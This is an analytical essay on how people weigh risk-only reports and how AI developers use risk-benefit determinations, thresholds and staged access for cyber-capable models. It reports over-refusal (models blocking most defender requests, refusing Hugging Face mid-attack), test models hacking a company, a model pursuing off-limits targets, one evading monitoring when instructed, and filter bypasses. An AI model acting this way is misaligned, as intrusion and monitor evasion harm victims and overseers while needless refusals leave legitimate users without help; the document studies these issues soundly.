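Someone reading a report on a single AI model is like a student in Hsee's study who saw only one dictionary. She can easily react to a description of a cyberattack, but may not know whether a 2% chance of one is high for this kind of product. Adding a list of benefits won't necessarily help, because a claim that the model would save scientists a million hours is just as hard to judge alone. Figures for an older model, or for the same model with restricted access, would give her something to compare it with. Hsee's results therefore give more direct support to the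 options-first assessments that *Science and Decisions* proposed than to adding benefits to a risk report.

Support for a ban can depend on the alternative offered. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. This isn't a clean test of joint evaluation, because the second question described a safer data centre as well as offering a different choice.

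Comparison has its own drawbacks. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who see options side by side can exaggerate small differences that would hardly matter to them once they had chosen. A regulator comparing two models might focus on a three-point gap in test scores even though both are dangerous.

### Does it help to explain that a finding is only a hazard?

The joint announcement on aspartame gave readers a safe dose alongside the hazard class. A simpler remedy would be to tell readers what kind of finding they are reading. *Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) tested this with IARC's press release on mobile phones, whose radiation IARC had classed as possibly carcinogenic. One group read the original. A second read it with added text presenting it as a hazard identification, and a third with added text presenting it as a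 risk assessment.

Fewer people in the group given the hazard explanation mistook the press release for a risk assessment, but the three groups did not differ in how risky they thought mobile phones were.

Across all the groups, people who believed that IARC had only identified a hazard saw less risk. Freudenstein and colleagues recommend helping the public to understand the difference between a hazard and a risk, but their own explanation changed some people's understanding without measurably changing how much risk they saw. People who were less worried to begin with may have been readier to read the finding as only a hazard.

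In another experiment, *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues tested how far readers extend a finding. They gave 629 people either an excerpt from the press release or a version making clear that the possible cancer risk concerned only mobile phones. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, summarises the result in the title of its notice, *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*. Stating which uses a finding covers may therefore help more than explaining the word "hazard".

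Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, ran three experiments with 344 German students on how to report uncertainty:

- Hazard: some students read that mobile phone radiation can cause headaches, and others that it was only likely to. The uncertain version lowered their confidence in the assessors' competence.
- Size of the risk: some read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, and others that the figure was between 100 and 2,400. This made no detectable difference to perceived risk, fear or anything else the researchers measured.
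- Protection: some read that exposure limits protect health, and others that nobody could be sure the limits were sufficient. The doubt increased fear but didn't reduce trust in the limits.

The leukaemia result is surprising, since the upper figure is 24 times the lower one. The students may have focused only on the upper figure. But each experiment had only about a hundred participants, divided among four versions of the text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

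### Messages about AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, to read about its energy use and emissions, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with reading nothing, reading about the benefits raised this rating by about 21 points, and reading about energy use and emissions lowered it by about 29.

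The negative text also lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 11 points, while the positive text had no significant effect on those ratings. This drop resembles the affect heuristic, but part of it may be a reasonable inference, since emissions do affect humanity. The texts differed in scope too, with the positive one focusing on saving energy in buildings and the negative one dealing with AI more broadly.

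Opinions about policy moved much less than beliefs. On another scale from −100 to 100, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. The positive text lowered it by about 4, which wasn't statistically significant. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after the positive text and fell by 6 after the negative one. Even a large change in people's beliefs about a technology may have little effect on which policies they support.

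In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the participants rated AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. Their views hardly changed on whether developers or users are responsible for harm, or on whether AI will replace workers. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive.

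These readers had no comparison group, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of that change. The drop in AI's overall rating is also hard to interpret because a single scale from positive to negative combines risks and benefits. The rating should fall when people learn of new dangers, even if they think the benefits are as large as before. The main experiment, with 718 other people, compared articles that described AI in human terms with articles that didn't, and found little or no difference. The articles' content seems to have mattered more than their style.

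Opinions about factory robots shifted less. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), 1,151 people from the German working population read a short, invented news article that was either favourable or unfavourable to robots working alongside people. On scales of 0 to 100, those who read a favourable article rated the robots about 6 points safer and 2 points more beneficial than those who read an unfavourable one. Since everyone read one or the other, the experiment can't show which kind had more influence.

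### Do experts and officials react in the same way?

Prior knowledge seems to reduce how much people's risk estimates change, but it doesn't prevent them from changing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The more familiar people already were with the subject, the less their estimates changed, and no self-described expert's estimate rose. The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend. The experts may have already known the arguments, in which case they might still react to new ones.

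Slovic and his colleagues surveyed members of the British Toxicological Society and found the same inverse relationship as in the public. They also asked the toxicologists to rate the risk of tiny exposures to various chemicals, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. The risk should have been very low in every case, yet the toxicologists rated it higher for the chemicals they felt worse about.

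Officials are prone to related errors. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. The staff chose differently when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. They were also worse at interpreting data when the correct answer conflicted with their political views. Discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of these biases. These experiments show that presentation can affect officials' judgment, but none of them left out benefits, so they don't show how officials would respond to a risk-only report.

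### From short texts to boardrooms

The effect should be weaker for a company's board than for these volunteers. Board members have days to consider a decision and can question each other. They also know roughly what the product will earn, so reading about its dangers is less likely to change their view of its commercial value.

But commercial value is only part of the benefit. Directors may have a good revenue forecast for an AI model but little idea how many patients it would help or how many software flaws defenders would fix with it. They have to guess those benefits, much as a student guesses the benefits of food preservatives, and they might guess lower after reading a company risk report that leaves the benefits out.

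Directors who are proud of a product are probably more likely to underestimate its dangers than to overestimate them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found elite groups such as chief executives, academics and policymakers optimistic about AI's potential benefits. A risk-only report may be a useful correction for such readers. It is more likely to make a regulator too cautious if the regulator has never used the product and expects more blame for an accident than for a delay.

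Public reactions could still influence a government through elections, though *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that few voters care about.

The experiments are good evidence that a short text about risk can lower ordinary readers' estimates of benefit, by about one point in ten on average. They are weak evidence about professional decisions, because nearly all of them measured ratings or opinions immediately after people read a page or two. A more direct test would give a large group of regulators a full risk report, give a random half of them an equally careful report on benefits as well, and compare their decisions. The cases would have to be close enough that a report on benefits could change the decision.

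## How do AI developers use risk reports when they decide to deploy?

If a written policy specifies how benefits should count, directors who read a risk report don't have to guess. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frontier safety frameworks, under which they consider benefits at different points in the decision.

### Where the frameworks let benefits in

Anthropic's written requirements are the most demanding. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, it assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

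The policy doesn't specify how to measure the benefits or how large they must be. It requires a fuller benefits analysis only when Anthropic has concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and is also relying partly on marginal risk, arguing that its systems add little to a danger that other developers would create anyway.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but its policy doesn't require the analysis to cover benefits. The document published closest to the release can therefore cover only risks, and the weighing of benefits may come months later.

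Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Meta promises to stop developing such a model if it can't reduce the risk below that threshold. For models below the threshold, Meta weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. The threshold is a little like the EU's ban on pesticides in certain hazard classes.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability. The test in Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is similarly whether the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Neither framework includes a separate step for weighing benefits against the remaining risk, though benefits can still influence what the company counts as sufficient or acceptable. When Google DeepMind announced its first framework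 in 2024, it acknowledged that stronger security could slow innovation and reduce access, and said it wanted to strike a balance.

### What Anthropic put on the benefit side

Anthropic made its first risk-benefit determination in the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

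The company then spent about four pages on three kinds of benefit:

- Useful applications: it offered nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
- Safety practices that others can copy: it had published methods for training models, testing them and blocking misuse.
- Information for the public: it had reported on its models' dangers, advised policymakers and supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

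The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic believed that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Anthropic did not measure the risks and benefits on a common scale.

Most of the listed benefits come from having Anthropic among the leading developers, whichever models it releases. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. If Anthropic had held that model back for three months or limited it to vetted users, it could still have given discounts to nonprofits and advised legislators. The list therefore does little to help a reader choose between a full release, a delay and staged access. *Science and Decisions* had recommended assessing each option to help with such choices.

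Many of the benefits are reductions in AI risk, such as better safety methods that make a catastrophe less likely, so a thorough risk-only assessment could have included them. Claude's ordinary usefulness to paying customers barely appears among the benefits, because Anthropic counted only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole. That baseline works for comparing benefits with marginal risk, but not with the absolute risk from the whole industry.

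Anthropic found that the risks were low but left one large question open, which it called a caveat. By building more powerful models, it may help competitors copy them and encourage more investment in AI. The company said it wasn't obvious whether speeding up AI development increases or reduces overall risk, or whether it does more good than harm.

Benefits played a clearer role in the chapter on novel biological weapons. Anthropic already ran filters to block help with known types of weapon. It had not extended them to every use that might help with a novel one, and warned that doing so could seriously hold back life-sciences research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. The company was comparing real options, and the benefits counted in favour of the narrower filters.

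By July, however, the policy promised protections for a wider set of biological uses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the filters on a later model as "draconian classifiers on everything biological".

Anthropic published the August edition on August 14. It had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company concluded that its models still passed the societal cost-benefit test, but acknowledged that this could change as they grew more capable.

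According to Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits Anthropic listed in August included the restricted release of a powerful model to cyber defenders, refusals to support some surveillance and autonomous weapons, and research on models' character and welfare. The benefits could still outweigh a somewhat higher risk, but Anthropic hadn't said how large they were, so readers couldn't tell how much further the risk could rise before the company failed its own test.

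Anthropic's separate *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. Cyber defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. The World Health Organization's Africa office used it to produce reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. To weigh the number of flaws found against a risk, a reader would need to know how many were fixed and how many the defenders would have found with a rival's model.

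### Could both sides go on one scale?

Anthropic published some numbers in August that allow a rough calculation of the risk. Mowshowitz reports its estimates for novel biological weapons that would do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Each potential attacker had a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one and a 1–10% chance of succeeding. If one succeeded, there was a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody would use the weapon or that it would escape.

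Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per attacker. Multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. If there are ten potential attackers, these figures imply an overall risk ten times as high, which matches the range Anthropic gave. It treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high overall estimate and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000.

The company also noted that a 1% yearly chance of another catastrophe like COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Suppose, then, that COVID-19 did $20 trillion of damage and a novel weapon would do $200 trillion. The expected damage is:

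- at 1 in 50 per decade, 0.002 × $200 trillion = $400 billion a year;
- at 1 in 20,000 per decade, 0.000005 × $200 trillion = $1 billion a year.

This is the danger from all sources, so the next step is to estimate how much of it Anthropic's models add. If the models made such an attack 1% more likely, they would add between $10 million and $4 billion of expected harm a year.

If each of the 10,000 scientists gains $1,000 a month from Anthropic's tools, the total is $120 million a year, which is twelve times the low estimate of the harm and about a thirtieth of the high one. The $1,000 and the 1% are invented, and the scientists are only some of the people who benefit. But a more careful study of the benefits might not show whether they outweigh the harm, because the high estimate of the harm is 400 times the low one. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's higher figures are too low, especially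 the chance that somebody would use a finished weapon or release it by accident.

The calculation also shows that a decision-maker learns little from the word "low", because a very unlikely catastrophe can do enough damage to outweigh a substantial benefit.

### Who makes the determination?

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it and decide what to develop and deploy. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

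The people who weigh the benefits of a release therefore run the company that profits from it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, stressed that it needs to keep releasing new models to stay competitive.

Mowshowitz objects to the August determination: "They would think that. Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He still sees merit in some of the claimed benefits and thinks much depends on how Anthropic behaves in future. A party with a stake in the decision can be right, but readers have less reason to rely on its verdict unless someone independent has checked it. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of IARC's conflict-of-interest rule or the EU's socio-economic committee for assessing benefits.

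Anthropic's policy does provide for external review of the risk assessment. Reviewers are asked to cover four topics: whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how the company could reduce the risks further. The list doesn't include the case for the benefits. A reviewer could still challenge that case as a key claim, since the policy lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their expertise in dangerous capabilities, which doesn't qualify them to estimate the value of faster drug research.

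A full external review is required only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has nevertheless reviewed a chapter on risk from each of the two reports. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February chapter on automated research. The chapter concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it couldn't easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found this conclusion inadequately supported. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer measure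 its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

Those employees knew the model well, but there were only a few of them, and they worked for the company that wanted to sell it. The criticism also weakens the risk-benefit determination, which started from the finding that the risks were low. If that finding is poorly supported, the determination's four pages on benefits can't make up for it.

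In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August chapter for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A published review is still weaker evidence when the company can veto it, because the public may never learn that a vetoed, unfavourable review existed.

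Another disclosure in August cast doubt on the earlier ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the filters off some of its contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months. According to Mowshowitz, roughly 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but the filters were presumably already off when it assessed its safeguards in February. A mistake like this could change a close decision, just as omitting a benefit could.

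### When it is costly to declare a danger

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. GovAI's Williams and Freund point out that such serious consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed a threshold.

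The formula for the evidence bar, F / (F + M), shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a false alarm (F) costs the company 10 in lost profits and a missed danger (M) causes 90 in harm. An impartial assessor would declare the threshold crossed once the probability that it had been crossed exceeded 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the company would bear only 10 of the 90, a purely self-interested assessor would wait until the probability exceeded 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%.

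In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The company revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

A model can now cross the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The July revision clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration. That reason makes sense, but the clarification also gives the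 company more room to say that a model has not crossed the threshold.

It narrowed the threshold for novel weapons in May. In the February version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts. Now it must be able to take the place of one of the world's leading specialists, who number perhaps a few hundred. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main danger but worries about ignoring the others.

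He expects leading developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions against an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good to him so far. He thinks companies should still honour thresholds they have come to consider too strict, because they will be tempted to rationalise when they are in a hurry to release something.

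Anthropic has sometimes resisted this pressure. Benzinga reports that the company acts as though its models can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also began writing sabotage risk reports for its most capable models instead of relying on its judgment that they were below the research threshold. But these precautions let it keep selling its models, so they test its willingness to declare a danger much less than a duty to pause would.

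In its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic presents its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Crossing a threshold now commits the company to less, so it has less reason to deny that a model has crossed one.

### When every developer points to the others

Anthropic explains this change as a response to competition. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their influence. That may be true, but every developer that considers itself careful can make the same argument.

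Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one of them. The expected harm is 100 as long as any of the models is available. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, so the withdrawal prevents no harm. Its customers also switch and lose benefits of 2. Each company can therefore honestly report a marginal risk of 0 and a marginal benefit of 2, and decide to keep selling. Yet if the five models together provide benefits of 60, the public would be better off without any of them.

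Better information about benefits wouldn't change this outcome, because each company already has the right numbers for its own decision. Their decisions therefore aren't distorted under the definition used here. The companies need a way to coordinate, or a regulator that can restrain them all.

Other developers have made their commitments depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

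Anthropic's policy limits how the company can use low marginal risk as an excuse. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it uses this excuse while the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also makes two promises about models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its precautions match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

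Neither Risk Report triggered the requirement for a fuller benefits analysis, because Anthropic rated all the main risks as low or very low. The policy therefore requires the least analysis of benefits when the company thinks the danger is small. This saves effort if the company is right, but the staff who might underestimate the danger also decide whether the stricter procedure applies.

### Do laws let benefits justify the risk?

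The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. The code doesn't call for weighing benefits separately at that point, but a company could consider them when it sets the criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

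California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can accept a risk because of a model's benefits if its own framework allows it to.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as they have under US chemical law, and developers would probably have pointed to their models' benefits.

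Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. Officials would start by considering a model's danger, but its usefulness could still count if they had to judge how much danger was too much. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed traits. It comes closest to the Delaney clause, because a listed trait alone would make a system illegal.

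### Has a report ever changed a release?

The Risk Reports can't have caused some of the releases they cover, because those releases came first. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale when Anthropic published its February report, and that report's risk-benefit determination concerned development and deployment "to date". The August report covers models as of 15 July. Evidence that went into the reports may have influenced earlier decisions, but the published determinations look more like justifications after the fact than instructions to a decision-maker.

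Anthropic held back one model in the August report, but without a stated reason, the case doesn't show that a finding of danger stopped a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping the powerful model for internal use, although the company wasn't slowing development in general. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Anthropic may also have given up little by holding it back. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the company describing the model as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, which it had already deployed.

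There is better evidence that findings of danger change the conditions of a release. For example, several companies took precautions against biological misuse in 2025, and Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model to selected users in 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. These decisions made the releases more cautious, but they don't show distortion, since a company that had studied the benefits thoroughly might have chosen the same restrictions.

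External review has at least changed a report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February chapter along the lines discussed in METR's updated review. That would better inform later readers, but Opus 4.6 remained on sale throughout.

In the clearest case of a risk study influencing a release, the study supported releasing the models. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone could make them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025), they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas, and added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

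The researchers had studied only the danger, and they wrote that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. OpenAI had announced months earlier that it planned to publish an open-weight model, and had delayed it for further safety tests, so it was probably already convinced of the benefits. A risk-only study can remove such a developer's last objection to releasing a model.

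## What do capability thresholds miss when the same skill helps attackers and defenders?

OpenAI studied only the dangers of its gpt-oss models before releasing them, and that was enough because the dangers turned out to be small. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had a harder choice, because each had built a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that the people who protect software wanted as much as criminals did.

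### What a test of skill leaves open

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, above "High". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

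A bank's security team uses both skills. It looks for flaws in the bank's systems, checks which ones an intruder could exploit, and repairs those first. It may also hire penetration testers, outsiders who attack the bank and report how they got in. A criminal needs the same skills, so a model's score on a test of them is the same whoever will use the model.

The harm and the benefit also depend on facts outside the model, such as how quickly defenders repair flaws, and these can change while the model stays the same.

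Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Debates about release often merge the two. Toh and Jain propose broad access to weak systems, registration for stronger ones and vetting for the strongest, with independent bodies setting the tiers. A developer can use a capability threshold to recognize when the decision about access has become urgent, but the threshold doesn't determine who should get access or on what terms.

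### Anthropic restricts Mythos, then splits it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic feared severe damage if such skills spread to careless or hostile users, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs.

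Anthropic didn't withhold the model completely, because defenders could use the same skills to repair software. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations. It chose organisations for which a compromise of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic was therefore choosing users partly by how much good their access would do, which no test of the model's skill could measure.

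A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but filters passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the hacking filters. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic product manager said the company was releasing Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Both versions had the same underlying skill, so a threshold for the unfiltered model's skill couldn't have separated them.

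Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's filters and used the model to identify several flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models already on the market could identify the same flaws, which would put the marginal risk close to zero.

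Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered what defenders and other users would lose. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

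Anthropic changed the limit in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new public version could look for flaws but not develop exploits for them. This suited programmers repairing their own code but was less useful to penetration testers, whose requests still went to a weaker model unless Anthropic had vetted them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the two models Anthropic released in November, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

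### OpenAI slows Astra, then releases it

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A newer model, Astra, played no part in the attack. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

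OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

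On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to receive that label. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards were now good enough for release, and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

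Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold therefore delayed Astra by a few weeks and changed the terms of its release. OpenAI said it wanted to let defenders find flaws before attackers did, while preventing people from misusing Astra and preventing Astra from breaking into systems without anyone's permission.

The second kind involves a different trade-off, because no defender benefits from a model that breaks in uninvited. A model's skill is also a poor guide to how likely it is to do this. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with very hard tasks and tempting targets that were off limits. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more skilled model, did so in none. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told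 it to try.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to vetted defenders on 10 August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often this model and others responded to a set of advanced cybersecurity requests. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme, with a basic tier (Blue) and a more permissive one (Red).

| Model | Who can use it | Requests completed |
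|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, outer filters removed | Approved defenders (Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders (Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved defenders (Red) | 95.0% |

On these requests, defenders gained almost nothing from access to the basic tier, because the model itself still refused even though OpenAI had removed the outer filters. The company nevertheless recommends this tier as a starting point for most defenders, who may mainly need help reviewing code or responding to incidents.

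OpenAI chose to test requests for help with advanced, sensitive tasks, so the 98% in the table doesn't measure how much defensive work safeguards block overall. A developer has good reason to refuse many of these requests when it doesn't know who is asking. To estimate how much the refusals hinder defenders, we would need to know how many of the refused requests came from defenders and how well they managed without an answer.

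Forlini reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help against the July attack, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The refusals deprived a victim of help during an emergency and may have done little to stop attackers, who could use the Chinese model too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

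OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also acknowledged the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing flaws.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a harmful one is less likely to get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocking requests on weak evidence is easier to justify because handing the user to a weaker model usually hurts her less than refusing to answer.

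On average, the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. But an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users are biologists who trigger a filter in every session, and no one else ever triggers one. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the filters interrupt only 4% of sessions, yet the model is nearly useless for biology.

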